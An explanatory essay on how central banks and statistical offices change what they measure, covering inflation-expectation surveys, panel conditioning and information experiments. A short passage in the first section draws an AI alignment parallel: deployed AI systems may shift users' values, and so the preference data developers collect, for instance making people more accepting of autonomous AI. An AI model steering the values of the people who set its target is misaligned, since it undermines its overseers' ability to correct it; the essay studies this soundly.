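# Central banks and statistical offices as institutions that shape what they measure, and what AI alignment can take from them

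## How an institution can change what it measures

A central bank is a public institution that manages a country's money, and a statistical office is one that produces official figures on things such as prices, jobs and output. In the United States these are the Federal Reserve (the Fed) and the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which is one of several statistical agencies. In Britain they are the Bank of England and the Office for National Statistics. Both kinds of institution are part of the society they measure, and their questions, announcements, decisions and definitions can all change what they are trying to measure. People who run surveys, price indices and interest-rate policy have spent decades working out how to deal with this.

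### What a central bank does

A central bank's main tool is a short-term interest rate. When the Fed raises its target range for the federal funds rate, the rate at which banks lend to one another overnight, other borrowing costs tend to follow. Households and firms then spend less, and after a delay prices rise more slowly.

Most central banks use this tool to hold inflation at a stable target rate, as the IMF's *Back to Basics* (2023) explains. The European Central Bank (ECB) aims for 2% over the medium term. The ECB's *Why were inflation expectations part of our strategy review?* calls this target symmetric, meaning that the bank considers inflation that is too low as undesirable as inflation that is too high. The Fed has a mandate from Congress to promote maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. The Federal Reserve's *Statement on Longer Run Goals* (2026)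 translates "stable prices" into 2% annual inflation in one statistic, the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE). The Fed sets no number for employment because nobody can measure the maximum level directly and it changes mostly for reasons outside monetary policy.

### Why expectations matter

Inflation expectations are what households, firms, forecasters or investors believe future inflation will be. Economists can't observe these beliefs directly, so they estimate them from surveys and from financial instruments whose returns depend on future inflation. The Banco de España's *What are inflation expectations?* gives the usual account of why they matter, which is that they affect ordinary decisions. Someone who expects high inflation buys a car now instead of next year. When firms and workers expect low inflation, firms raise prices more slowly and workers accept smaller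 pay rises. Across the economy, such decisions account for a large part of inflation.

Inflation expectations also affect the real interest rate, which is roughly the stated rate minus expected inflation. A firm that borrows at 5% and expects 2% inflation faces a real rate of about 3%. If it comes to expect 4% inflation, the real rate drops to about 1% without any action by the central bank. Borrowing is now cheaper, so spending is likely to rise, which pushes prices up further. To restrain spending more than before, the central bank has to raise its rate by more than expected inflation has risen. Conversely, if interest rates are already near their floor and people start to expect lower inflation, the real rate rises and the bank has little room to cut.

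Central banks therefore want long-run expectations to stay near the target when current inflation moves, which economists call being anchored. For example, the median American household in August 2026 expected inflation of 3.6% one year ahead and 3.0% five years ahead, according to the New York Fed's *Medium-Term Inflation Expectations Tick Down; Unemployment Expectations Deteriorate* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Inflation Expectations Hold at 3.9% as Job Concerns Grow* (2026) reported that by October the one-year figure had risen to 3.9%, while the five-year figure was still 3.0%. In the euro area, the one-year figure rose from 3.1% to 3.5% between September and October, while the five-year figure stayed at 2.5%, according to The Brussels Times' *Euro zone inflation perceptions soar as expectations for income growth plunge* (2026).

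The long-run numbers held steady while the short-run ones moved, which meets half of the definition. They fit the other half less well, because both long-run figures are above 2%. The European one is the highest since that series began in August 2022. Households tend to give higher numbers than professional forecasters do, so a median of 3% doesn't by itself show that expectations have become unanchored. Changes over time are probably more informative than the level.

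Davidson (2026) notes in an Atlanta Fed article, *Inflation Expectations Matter a Lot. But Why?*, that every post-meeting statement from the Fed's rate-setting committee since August 2009 has mentioned inflation expectations. The classic argument that expectations drive inflation is based on the 1970s, when high inflation led people to expect more of it, workers asked for raises to compensate, and firms raised prices to pay for the raises. More recently, US inflation fell from over 7% in mid-2022 to 2.3% in September 2024 without undue damage to the labour market, and some Fed economists attribute this in part to stable expectations.

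Neither episode settles whether expectations drive inflation. Patrick Higgins, an economist at the Atlanta Fed, told Davidson that in the 1970s and 1980s expectations sometimes rose only after inflation had risen, and that it is hard to say what caused what. Davidson also cites a finding that firms' reports of their own costs closely track official inflation, but this would also happen if firms were just noticing inflation as it arrived. Better evidence comes from four economists at the Fed's Board, who found that Americans who expected inflation to keep rising after the pandemic were more likely to look for a better-paid job. This links belief to action, but it remains a conjecture that such job searches raise wages overall.

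In a paper from inside the Fed, *Why Do We Think That Inflation Expectations Matter for Inflation?*, Rudd (2021) reviewed the theory and the data and concluded that the belief that expectations help determine inflation rests on "extremely shaky foundations". Rudd warned that policymakers who hold this belief uncritically could make serious mistakes. Central banks still act on it and work hard to shape what people expect.

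### What a statistical office does

Official statistics are the figures that public agencies compile about a country's economy, population, society and environment. The closest thing to an international rulebook for them is the UN General Assembly's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2014), ten principles that the UN's Statistical Commission first adopted in 1994. Under the first principle, agencies should serve the government, the economy and the public impartially, because citizens are entitled to public information. Other principles require agencies to choose their methods on strictly professional grounds, explain their sources and methods, and keep individual answers confidential.

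Once published, these figures affect payments and policy. The US government raises Social Security pensions each year in line with a consumer price index, and unions and landlords use such indices in their contracts. Central banks depend on them too. People judge whether the Fed has hit its inflation target by the PCE index, which a separate agency, the Bureau of Economic Analysis, compiles rather than the Fed itself.

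### Four ways to alter the thing measured

An institution can change what it measures just by asking about it. When inflation is low, most people barely think about it, and according to the IMF's explainer, many judge all prices by one they see often, such as petrol. When a survey asks such a person about next year's inflation, she has to come up with a number. If she knows the same question is coming next month, she may look up the official figure or start watching prices at the supermarket. The New York Fed keeps members of its panel of about 1,300 household heads for up to 12 months. By her last interview, a member may know more about inflation than the people she represents, an effect survey researchers call panel conditioning.

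However, survey answers can change even when beliefs don't. The University of Michigan moved its long-running consumer survey from the telephone to the internet a couple of years ago. People apparently type in higher inflation numbers than they would give to an interviewer, Higgins told Davidson. The reading went up, though beliefs may not have changed.

A central bank can also change beliefs by announcing a view. Once it publishes an inflation target of 2%, people can adopt that number as their own forecast, and the Banco de España describes the public doing so when the target is clear and predictable. Someone who has never thought about prices in 2031 can answer "2%" in a survey because the bank has promised it. The bank wants this result, but it learns less from the survey because respondents are partly guessing what the bank itself will do (economists call this the reflection problem).

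An institution can also change what it measures by acting on a prediction. Suppose a central bank's staff forecast 4% inflation for next year, the bank raises interest rates in response, and inflation comes in at 2.5%. The forecast was wrong because the bank acted on it. Acting on a prediction can also help make it come true. A lender who predicts that a customer will default, and charges her more for that reason, makes the default more likely. Machine-learning researchers call such predictions performative. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, contrasts them with ordinary modelling, which assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution D. In the performative case, the data follow a distribution D(θ) that depends on the model's parameters θ, and the modeller has to judge the model by its average error on the data that its own use brings about.

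A statistical office also shapes what it measures through its definitions, though less visibly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts a person without a job as unemployed if she is available for work and has actively looked for it in the past four weeks. Someone who wants a job but gave up looking two months ago isn't counted in the headline rate. If the bureau widened the definition to include her, the rate would jump even if nobody had lost a job. Most people who hear the rate on the news don't know the definition, and for them "unemployment" comes to mean whatever the bureau counts. The bureau can't avoid this, because it can't calculate an unemployment rate without a definition, and every definition leaves somebody out.

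Central banks exert all four influences, often in the same month. A statistical office mostly asks questions and sets definitions. It publishes figures without taking a view on what they should be, and leaves others to act on them.

### Intended and unintended influence

That difference in roles determines which influences are acceptable. A central bank is supposed to move expectations. The Fed's committee says openly that it is "prepared to act forcefully" to keep longer-term inflation expectations anchored, and it names the level it wants, 2%. If a household lowers its forecast from 5% to 2% after hearing the Fed's chair, the policy has worked as intended.

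In a September speech, *The institutional form of independent central banks*, the governor of the Bank of England argued that an unelected central bank gets its authority from elected representatives (Bailey, 2026). In the Bank's case, Parliament defines the objectives, grants the powers and can change the framework, and the Bank answers for its decisions to a committee of the House of Commons. Bailey also argued that stable money is a public good, valuable to everyone whatever their views on tax or spending. He is not neutral on this, and he grants that interest rates affect borrowers and savers differently and that critics find central banks too close to finance or too remote from citizens. His argument still gives a usable test for whether an institution may change what it measures, which is whether someone outside the institution has said in which direction it may do so.

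The Fed passes that test a little less cleanly. Congress asked for stable prices, but the committee itself judged that this means 2% inflation. As a safeguard, the committee states the number in a public document that it reviews every January, and it holds a public review of its whole strategy roughly every five years.

A statistical office is not allowed to do this. Its staff may know that a lower inflation figure would calm wage demands and please the finance minister, but they are supposed to disregard that. Its figures influence wages, pensions and markets, which is harmless as long as the office would have produced the same figures if nobody had stood to gain from them. The UN principles allow the office to influence opinion deliberately in one way, by commenting when people misread or misuse its statistics.

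An intended effect can still be harmful. An institution can do harm by pushing people where nobody authorised it to push them, or by spoiling its own measurements, and even a legitimate policy can cause the second harm. Suppose households learn to tell surveyors "2%" while they go on bargaining for raises of 5%. The central bank would see anchored expectations and might leave interest rates too low. Brent Meyer of the Atlanta Fed raises a version of this worry in Davidson's article when he asks how policymakers can be sure that they measure the expectations people really act on. A measurement can also get worse without harming the person measured. The panel member who starts following the news about prices may manage her money better for it, but she has become a worse guide to people outside the panel.

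Developers of AI systems are moving into a similar position. An alignment target is whatever a developer trains a system to follow, which may be instructions, preferences, principles or values. Much of this comes from people. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes one common method that trains models on human preferences and another that uses written principles to generate the training feedback. The finished system then talks with many people and may change what they prefer and value. If it does, some of the answers the developer gets when it asks the public for an updated target will reflect the system's influence. Großmann calls this possibility performative target shift. His example, that widespread use of AI might make people more willing to accept AI systems acting on their own, is plausible, but the paper offers it as an illustration and does not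 measure it. Developers have no target for their users' values comparable to a central bank's 2% inflation target, and it is an open question how they can keep learning from a public that their own systems influence and who has the authority to say which influences are acceptable.

An institution that both measures and influences people faces its tasks in a fairly natural order. It first has to ask people what they think without changing their answers, and find out how much of its own message they have heard. It then has to use answers that already reflect its policy, decide how much to say when everyone is listening, and check whether relationships in past data still hold after a policy change. Next, it has to decide how to separate the people who produce statistics from those who regulate and use them, how to protect the producers when a government dislikes the results, how to change a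 price index without losing the public's trust, and how to consult the public on strategy. AI developers also have to measure how far a system changes the values it learned from people, and work out which of the older safeguards apply to AI.

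## Surveying expectations without changing them

A survey of inflation expectations is usually meant to find out what people believe before anyone prompts them, but almost every choice in its design prompts them a little. Three large household surveys differ in how often they question the same person. The New York Fed questions its panel members online every month for up to a year. The ECB's Consumer Expectations Survey works in much the same way, but its panel is far larger, with about 19,000 people in eleven countries, and they can take part up to 24 times. The University of Michigan interviews people at most twice, six months apart.

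### Who asks, and in what words

The New York Fed and the ECB run their own surveys, so they can choose the questions and add new ones when they need them. But a respondent who knows a central bank is asking may think of its inflation target instead of the prices she sees when shopping. The bank is also collecting evidence on its own credibility, which raises a question about how to divide duties between institutions. A university has both problems to a lesser degree. It is hard to say how much the sponsor's name affects the answers, because the three surveys differ in many other ways.

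The ECB recruits some of its survey respondents by dialling random telephone numbers and most of the rest through existing online panels (Gautier and Montornès, 2025, *Measuring Households' Inflation Expectations in the Euro Area*). A respondent who is new to the ECB's survey may therefore already have filled in many others.

The surveys also differ in wording. The ECB asks how much "prices in general" will change over the next twelve months in the respondent's country, while the New York Fed asks about inflation by name. "Inflation" is the quantity the central bank cares about, but many people don't understand it well. In *Learning-through-Survey in Inflation Expectations*, Kim and Binder report that only 52% of new members of the New York Fed's panel correctly answered a test question about whether money in a savings account paying 1% would buy less after a year of 2% inflation. Everyone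 understands "prices", but the word can lead people to think of petrol or their own groceries. Asking about "inflation" probably also makes it easier to learn between interviews, because curious respondents have a term to look up. Neither of these papers compared the two wordings, so it is unclear how much of the difference between surveys comes from them.

### One number or ten bins

The simplest format is a point forecast, a single number such as 4%. The New York Fed and the ECB ask for one, then show respondents ten ranges, or bins, and ask them to spread 100 points across the bins according to how likely each is. The bins run from a price fall of 12% or more to a rise of 12% or more and are narrower near zero.

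Bins show how sure people are. Two people may both say 4%, but one may put all her points between 2% and 4% while the other spreads hers from -4% to 12%. Bins also limit extreme answers. For its headline figure, the New York Fed calculates the mean implied by each person's bins and publishes the median of those means.

However, the bins also hint at which answers are reasonable. Someone who was about to say 20% can see that the ranges are centred on zero and the last one starts at 12%, and may conclude that 20% is a silly answer. In Kim and Binder's data, almost a third of first-time respondents gave point forecasts outside the range from -12% to 12%, and over half gave forecasts outside -4% to 4%. The averages from the bins were notably lower than those from the point forecasts. In effect, respondents had already learned something from the questionnaire during their first interview. Gorodnichenko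 and Coibion (2025), in *What's happening with inflation expectations?*, add that fixed bins introduce a bias as inflation rises, because the ranges stay where they were when inflation was low.

Bin questions are also hard to answer. Mitchell, Shiroff and Braitsch (2024), in *Practice Makes Perfect*, checked whether each New York Fed respondent's point forecast was compatible with the probabilities she assigned to the bins. Only about half of newcomers gave compatible answers at the one-year horizon. Roughly a quarter of those who used at least three bins gave answers with more than one peak, as if they expected either low or high inflation but nothing in between. Some people may really believe that, but confusion seems a more likely explanation for many of them.

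### Fresh respondents or a panel

Whether to survey the same people again is the design choice with the largest measured effect. A panel lets researchers track how each person's beliefs change, which controls for everything about that person that stays the same. It also saves money on recruiting. But taking part in one survey can change how people answer the next, an effect called panel conditioning.

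To measure it, Kim and Binder used New York Fed data from June 2013 to October 2020 and estimated, in simplified notation,

expectation = β(s) + α(i) + γ(t) + error.

Here s is a person's tenure, the number of interviews she has done. The term α(i) captures whatever is constant about person i, and γ(t) captures whatever affected everyone at time t. The first interview is the baseline, so β(12) is the average change in a person's answer between her first interview and her twelfth, after allowing for events in the economy.

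Two problems could spoil this estimate. The first is that people who stay in the survey differ from people who leave. In the sample Mitchell and colleagues used, 30% of first-time respondents were under 40, compared with 25% of those in their twelfth interview. Kim and Binder therefore based their main estimate on people who completed all twelve interviews, and they got similar results from people who dropped out early or skipped a month. The second is that the month a person joined and the number of interviews they have done together determine the current month, so a regression can't separate the three effects. Kim and Binder got around this by letting γ change only every quarter.

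After one interview, one-year expectations fell by 1.2 percentage points. By the twelfth, they were 2.6 points lower than at the start, and people's uncertainty, measured by the spread of their bins, had fallen by 34%. The effect was larger for people who were initially unsure, and smaller for retirees and for people with more education or income. Expectations about people's own earnings barely changed, which makes sense if the survey works by drawing attention to a topic, since most people already follow their own earnings.

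Gautier and Montornès ran a similar test on the ECB survey, with over 950,000 responses from about 100,000 people between 2020 and 2024. Their main estimate uses people who took part exactly 24 times, and it allows for separate monthly changes in each country. One-year expectations fell by about half a point after the first interview, about 1.5 points by the sixth and about 2 points after a year, then stayed roughly level. Three-year expectations fell by about 1.5 points. Extreme answers account for part of the decline, as the one-year effect shrank to about 1 point with a method that gives them less weight.

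They also split households by the accuracy of their first estimate of current inflation, calling a household attentive if its estimate was within 2 points of the official figure. About 40% were attentive. The effect was close to zero for attentive households and about 3 points after six months for inattentive ones.

That contrast is striking, but I wouldn't read all of it as learning.

 

People who give an unusually high answer once tend to give a more ordinary one the next time, whether or not they have learned anything, and most of those people are in the inattentive group. The same caution applies to the paper's finding that the average fall comes mainly from the roughly 15% who started at 10% or more, while people who started at 4% or below moved up. This tendency can exaggerate the differences between groups, but it can't easily explain why the overall average falls.

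### Learning or fatigue

A respondent's answer may fall because she has started to follow the news, or because she is bored and wants to finish. To tell these apart, Gautier and Montornès compared each forecast with actual inflation in the respondent's country a year later. Most households expect too much inflation. If learning explained all of a 2-point fall in their expectations, their average error should also fall by about 2 points. It fell by only about 1 point, so they concluded that better forecasting explains only about half of the effect.

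Suppose, for example, that inflation turns out to be 3%. Three people lower their forecasts from 6% to 4%, so each of their errors shrinks by 2 percentage points. A fourth lowers hers from 2% to 0%, so her error grows by 2 points. The average forecast has fallen by 2 points, but the average error has fallen by only 1.

The ECB's questionnaire first asks whether prices will rise, fall or stay exactly the same. The last answer is tempting because anyone who picks it skips the next question, and the survey records a forecast of 0%. The share of these answers rose by about 10 percentage points over 24 months. When Gautier and Montornès left them out, the fall in expectations and the fall in errors were much closer in size. The share of people using three or more bins also fell by 10 percentage points, which could reflect either growing confidence or less effort.

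The one-half figure is specific to this period. Inflation surged unexpectedly in 2021 and 2022, so someone who correctly learned in early 2021 that inflation was low, and lowered her forecast, would have made a larger error and been scored as getting worse, even though she had learned something true.

The American data look more favourable to learning. Mitchell and colleagues found that by their sixth interview, households' average point forecast was as accurate as that of the professional forecasters in the Blue Chip survey. But inflation was low for most of those years and newcomers' forecasts were too high, so anything that lowered answers, even fatigue, would have improved accuracy. The Michigan survey offers better evidence, because the gap between repeat and new respondents changes with inflation. Repeat respondents expect 0.3 points less inflation than new ones on average. Kim and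 Binder found that this gap grew to about 0.8 points in 1982, when inflation was falling fast, and reversed in 2021, when inflation was rising, a pattern that fatigue alone wouldn't produce.

Kim and Binder also consider the explanation that newcomers have the same beliefs as everyone else but are bad at putting them into numbers. If practice only helps people express their beliefs, their later answers are the better guide to what the public thinks, but if it changes those beliefs, their first answers are. Kim and Binder think learning is more likely, because the size of the effect varies with economic events, but they don't rule out the alternative.

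### Correcting the published figure

The following numbers are an illustration. Suppose people's spontaneous expectations average 5%, and a survey has twelve equal groups, one for each month of participation. Answers are unbiased in the first month, 1 point too low in the second and 2 points too low in each of the other ten. The average bias is (0 + 1 + 10 × 2) / 12 = 1.75 points, so the published mean is 3.25%. With 1,200 respondents, the possible corrections look like this:

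| Method | Estimate | Answers used per month | New recruits per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3.25% | 1,200 | 100 |
| New entrants only | 5% | 100 | 100 |
| Adjustment by tenure | 5% | 1,200 | 100 |
| Three-month limit | 4% | 1,200 | 400 |

Using only new entrants removes the bias but discards eleven-twelfths of the answers. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 6 points, the margin of error rises from about 0.3 points to about 1.2. A real monthly change of half a point would then be hard to distinguish from sampling error. To restore the original precision, the survey would have to recruit 1,200 new people every month.

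Adjusting by tenure means adding 1 point to every second-month answer and 2 points to every later one. This keeps the whole sample and takes little effort, but it relies on the bias not having changed since researchers estimated it. When Gautier and Montornès applied both methods to the ECB survey, the two corrected series were close to each other and above the published one, and the series from new entrants was more volatile. The corrected and published series mostly moved together, except in about the first year of the survey. Everyone had joined at the same time, so the published average drifted down as the panel gained experience.

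A three-month limit removes less than half of the bias in the example and requires four times as many recruits. Gautier and Montornès describe this as a trade-off between cost and measurement. Kim and Binder suggest longer gaps between interviews, or recruiting more newcomers each month and inviting only some of them back. The second option would give researchers both a decent sample of newcomers' answers and a panel, but it also costs more.

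In a passage that Kim and Binder quote, New York Fed researchers defend leaving the figure uncorrected. They argue that the mix of new and experienced respondents is stable, so the bias is constant and the monthly changes are still accurate. In the example, if everyone's expectations rose by 1 point, the published mean would also rise by 1 point, from 3.25% to 4.25%.

The argument fails if new and experienced respondents react differently to the same news. Suppose a shock raises newcomers' average from 5% to 8%, while everyone else, having followed the news, keeps the same expectations. The published mean rises only to 3.5%. Something like this happened at the start of the pandemic in March 2020, when new respondents' point forecasts averaged 11.5% and repeat respondents' 2.4%. During the oil-price collapse of 2014 and early 2015, newcomers' expectations responded about 50% more strongly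 to petrol prices than those of the most experienced respondents. The published figure is therefore least reliable during shocks like these, when central banks most need it.

### Why the Michigan and New York Fed surveys disagree

In April 2026, median expected inflation in the New York Fed's survey was 3.6% for the year ahead and 3.0% for five years ahead, according to PYMNTS's *Household Inflation Anxiety Edges Higher in NY Fed Poll*. Michigan's figures that month were 4.7% for the year ahead and 3.5% for the long run. Michigan's long-run figure rose to 3.9% in May, according to the release quoted by MishTalk (2026), while the New York Fed's five-year figure was still 3.0% in June (Quartz, 2026). A reader of Michigan's survey might well doubt that long-run expectations were anchored, as a reader of the New York Fed's would think.

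Gorodnichenko and Coibion saw a similar gap in 2025 and argued that the Michigan survey was right. They recalculated the New York Fed's results using means instead of medians, point forecasts instead of bins, and only first-time respondents. The gap disappeared, and year-ahead expectations were around 5% to 6% in all the surveys they looked at, including their own quarterly survey of about 20,000 households. They also called long-run expectations "unambiguously unanchored".

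Their case that the New York Fed's design lowers its figure is strong, but it is less clear how much of the gap between the two headline numbers comes from panel conditioning. The choice between means and medians can't explain the gap, because Michigan's headline figure is also a median, as The Rio Times' *US Inflation Fear Eases to 3.7% in November* (2026) notes. The 2.6-point effect applies to point forecasts, but the New York Fed's headline uses averages taken from bins, for which Kim and Binder found a fall of only about half a point. If that still holds, panel conditioning explains roughly half of the 1.1-point gap in April 2026. The bins themselves probably explain some of the rest, and wording may matter too.

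The means also depend heavily on the people with the most extreme forecasts. Gorodnichenko and Coibion reply that those answers contain information, because the mean follows petrol prices closely. This does help show what people notice, but a mean that follows petrol prices this closely may contain little information about inflation five years from now. Michigan's year-ahead median can swing sharply too. It fell from 4.7% in October to 3.7% in November 2026, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Consumer Sentiment Improves More Than Previously Estimated November* (2026), as petrol prices were falling.

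The Michigan survey is the better guide to the level of spontaneous expectations, since its respondents have had little practice. The New York Fed's survey is better for following the same people over time, but over 85% of its respondents in a typical month have answered before, so a steady five-year figure is weak evidence that the wider public's expectations are anchored. The figure may better reflect the expectations of attentive people, such as those planning a large purchase, whom a central bank also has reason to care about.

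Comparing each survey with its own past makes it easier to judge whether expectations are anchored. Michigan's long-run figure was 3.5% in October 2026, above its 2024 range of 2.8% to 3.2%, according to Surveys of Consumers' *Preliminary Results for October 2026* (2026). That suggests expectations have loosened somewhat, though the survey's move to the internet makes comparisons with earlier years less reliable. Answers from new entrants alone in the New York Fed's survey would be the obvious check, but outside researchers get the individual responses only after about a year. The New York Fed could publish that series every month alongside its headline figure, with a warning about the small sample.

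## Finding out how much of the central bank's message households hear

A household may expect 2% inflation because it believes the central bank's promise, or because prices have been stable for years and it has stopped thinking about them. Its survey answer is the same either way, but the bank's message influenced it only in the first case. To tell the two cases apart, researchers ask people what they know about the bank, and run experiments in which they show some people a message and check whether their expectations change.

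### Asking people what they know

For *Monetary Policy Communications and Their Effects on Household Inflation Expectations* (2022), Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber surveyed about 25,000 Americans in May and June 2018. One question was what inflation rate the Fed was trying to achieve in the long run. Among those who answered in May, fewer than 20% gave the correct figure of 2%. Barely half gave a number between 0% and 5%, and almost 40% said 10% or more.

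It is unlikely that 40% of Americans really believed the Fed wanted double-digit inflation. The May questionnaire had no "don't know" option, so people who didn't know had to guess, and guessers tend to round to multiples of five. Almost nobody answered 6%, 7%, 8% or 9%. The result is better read as a measure of how many people had never heard of the target than of what people thought it was.

A more recent survey, sponsored by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, covered far more countries but used an easier question. It polled about 1,000 adults in each of 31 economies in March and April 2025. Most people could pick out what their central bank was from five options. Only about half knew that keeping prices stable was one of its goals, and respondents more often named financial stability, economic growth and a stable exchange rate. Recognition was higher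 in emerging economies than in rich ones, perhaps because people pay more attention to a central bank where inflation has been less stable.

In the same survey, people who knew the bank's name and its price goal expected lower inflation over the next year. But so did people with more education, more income and better financial literacy, and they are probably the ones who know what a central bank does. Asking people what they know therefore can't show whether the bank's message itself lowered their expectations.

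### How an information experiment works

Random assignment solves this problem. Researchers first ask everyone what inflation they expect, which gives each person's prior belief. They then divide people at random into groups, show each group a different true fact and show a control group nothing. They ask everyone about inflation again to get the posterior belief, and once more some months later to see how much of the change remains. Because people were assigned at random, the groups should differ only in the message they saw. Random assignment also controls for panel conditioning, since experienced and new survey members are equally common in every group.

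The standard way to describe what people do with the message is

posterior = (1 − G) × prior + G × message,

where G is the weight a person puts on the message, between 0 and 1. Suppose someone expects 6% inflation and reads that the Fed's target is 2%. If G is 0.75, her new forecast is 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 2 = 3%. If G is 0.25, it is 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5%. In theory, G is high when the message seems precise and tells her something new, and low when she already knows it or doubts it.

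The average change in forecasts can be a poor guide to G. Weber, Candia and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me Something I Don't Already Know*, give the example of two people who expect 0% and 4% and then read the number 2%. Each moves halfway to the message, to 1% and 3%, but their average is still 2%, so a researcher who looked only at averages would conclude that the message had no effect. The better method is to plot posteriors against priors. The line has a slope of 1 if people ignore the message, because those who started 4 points apart stay 4 points apart, and it is flat if everyone adopts the message.

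In practice the slope is below 1 even in the control group. Because people dislike answering the same question twice, researchers usually ask for the prior with probability bins and the posterior as a single number, and this change of format adds noise. Weber and colleagues therefore measure how much flatter the line is for people who read the message than for people who didn't. A scaled effect of −0.75 means the message removed three-quarters of the weight on the prior.

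The equation fits groups better than individuals. *State-Dependent Sticky Expectations* (Eva, Lamla and Pfajfar, 2025) gave American and German households professional forecasts of inflation, some with a narrow range around them and some with a wide one. A wide range made people less likely to change their own forecasts, but those who did changed them about as much as people who saw a narrow range. If three out of four people lower their forecasts from 6% to 2% and the fourth ignores the message and stays at 6%, the average is 3%, the same as if all four had used a G of 0.75.

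People in these two experiments were also more likely to update when the message was above their prior than when it was below. This makes it harder for a central bank to reassure a public that expects too much inflation.

### What Americans did with the Fed's messages

Coibion and colleagues ran eight such treatments in their 2018 survey, each on one-ninth of the sample, and used the remaining ninth as the control group. One treatment was a placebo, the irrelevant fact that the US population had grown by 2% in three years, to test whether people just repeat any number they have recently read. The table gives the average change in expected inflation relative to the control group, in percentage points.

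| What people read | At once | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation over the past year (2.3%) | −1.03 | −0.03 | +0.20 |
| The Fed's target (2%) | −0.99 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| The Fed's inflation forecast (1.9%) | −1.07 | −0.24 | +0.14 |
| The Fed's full post-meeting statement | −1.19 | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| A *USA Today* article on the same meeting | −0.44 | −0.12 | +0.09 |
| The recent rise in petrol prices | +1.48 | −0.18 | −0.15 |
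| The unemployment rate | −0.33 | −0.29 | −0.13 |
| Population growth (placebo) | −0.22 | −0.10 | +0.03 |

The margin of error is about 0.2 points either way, so most of the figures in the last two columns could be due to chance. The falls are relative to a control group that had also switched from bins to a single number, a format that tends to produce higher answers. This is how a message of 2% could produce a fall of a full point when the average prior was only 2.5%.

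A single sentence about the target worked about as well as the Fed's whole statement, which is written in dense official language, and its effect lasted a little longer. Most of the effect was gone within three months, and all of it within six. People had apparently forgotten what they read. After three months, those who had read the target had lowered their estimate of it by only about a third of a point, and after six months the change was indistinguishable from zero.

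The newspaper article had less than half the effect of the official statement, although it was easier to read and covered the same decision. Coibion and colleagues think people discount the news media. In a later survey, respondents rated social media the most credible source, and newspapers less credible than the government or friends. People with no more than a high-school education didn't respond to the article on average, though they responded strongly to the official figures. But some of the difference probably comes from the wording. One of the article's two versions said inflation was "creeping higher", and people who read that version lowered their forecasts by less.

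Petrol prices had the largest effect at first, though petrol accounts for only about 5% of an average household's spending. The message about unemployment was good news to most people, who had thought unemployment was higher than it was. They lowered their inflation forecasts in response, although textbook theory links lower unemployment to higher inflation. They seem to think of the economy as doing well or badly in general, with low inflation and low unemployment going together.

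The placebo, a population figure, moved the average by only about 0.2 points, and Coibion and colleagues conclude that repeating a recently read number matters little. But by the scaled measure, the placebo also removed about a third of the weight on the prior, compared with about three-quarters for past inflation and two-thirds for the Fed's target. Some of the apparent learning may therefore be people repeating a number they had just read. Part of the target's effect was still there three months later, which suggests that at least some of the learning was real.

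Coibion and colleagues could also check whether changed beliefs led to changed behaviour, because the people in the survey scan their shopping for a market-research company. Those whose inflation expectations rose because of a message spent more in total over the next six months, but they bought fewer cars, houses and other large items. The higher total spending fits the standard account of why expectations matter, but buying fewer large items contradicts the usual example of a person who buys a car now because she expects prices to rise.

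### When people already know

By 2021 inflation was on the news every night, and similar messages had much less effect. Weber and colleagues repeated the American experiment seven times up to 2023. The scaled effect of reading the latest inflation rate fell from about −0.75 in 2018 to about −0.25 in late 2021 and early 2022. In the euro area it was about −0.2 in late 2021, when inflation was around 5%, and indistinguishable from zero a year later. Pooling experiments from several countries, they estimate that each extra point of inflation brings the effect about 0.06 closer to zero, and that messages have no effect once inflation reaches about 11.5%.

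A message can fail because people already know it or because they don't believe it, and an experiment alone can't distinguish the two. Here the evidence favours the explanation that people already knew. As inflation rose, Americans' average estimate of current inflation moved close to the official figure. In a late 2022 experiment in the euro area, people who said they paid a lot of attention to inflation didn't respond to the message, while those who said they paid little attention still did.

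Experiments on firms mostly show the same pattern. Messages had large effects in every experiment in New Zealand, where inflation stayed at or below 2.5% from 2014 to 2019, but no effect in Uruguay, where inflation averaged about 8%. Timing weakens this comparison, because researchers measured firms' beliefs straight after the message in New Zealand but a month later in Uruguay, when any effect could have partly faded.

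In *Attention-Dependent Monetary Transmission to Household Beliefs*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Jeong, Ma and Yang (2025) studied which households react to policy news in ordinary life, without being shown it. They used Michigan survey respondents who took part twice, six months apart, between 1998 and March 2020. At the first interview, respondents said whether they had recently heard good or bad news about business conditions. Jeong and colleagues classed respondents as attentive if their answers matched the direction in which unemployment had moved over three months. They then measured how much the Fed surprised financial markets between the two interviews.

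After a surprise rise of 1 percentage point in interest rates, attentive people lowered their one-year inflation forecasts by 0.36 points. People who had the direction wrong showed no clear change, and people who had heard no news changed only slightly. Attentive people responded more strongly in recessions and when markets were volatile. Homeowners, shareholders and people under 35 responded clearly, while renters and the poorest quarter of households didn't.

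The measure of attention is crude. About 37% of respondents were right about the direction and 30% were wrong, so among those who had heard any news, the success rate was 56%, not much better than chance. The attentive group must therefore include many lucky guessers, who would weaken its measured response. People who were truly attentive may respond by much more than 0.36 points, though a contrast this clear is a little surprising from such a noisy measure.

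These results are compatible with the experiments, even though attentive people respond less to a message in a survey and more to news from the Fed. The inflation rate in a survey message has been public for weeks, so people who follow the news already know it and learn little from the message. A surprise interest-rate decision is new to everyone, but only people who follow the news find out about it.

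People who hear the news also may not interpret it as the bank intends. Grigoli, Sandri and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 25,000 US households for *What Households Think Monetary Policy Does* and found that people expect higher interest rates to raise prices, the opposite of what the Fed is trying to achieve. If so, a bank that publicised its rate rises more widely without explaining them could lead some households to expect higher prices.

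### Why experiments overstate ordinary communication

In an experiment, people read the central bank's message because it is on the next screen of a survey they have agreed to complete. In everyday life, they have to come across the message, take an interest in it and remember it.

Suppose that one household in five comes across the Fed's target in a given month. If reading about it lowers a household's forecast by 1 point, the national average falls by only 0.2 points. If those households read about it in a newspaper instead, and the effect is 0.44 points, the average falls by less than 0.1. Most of either drop will be gone three months later. Only about a quarter of those invited to the 2018 survey took part, so the people in the experiment may also be unusually willing to read.

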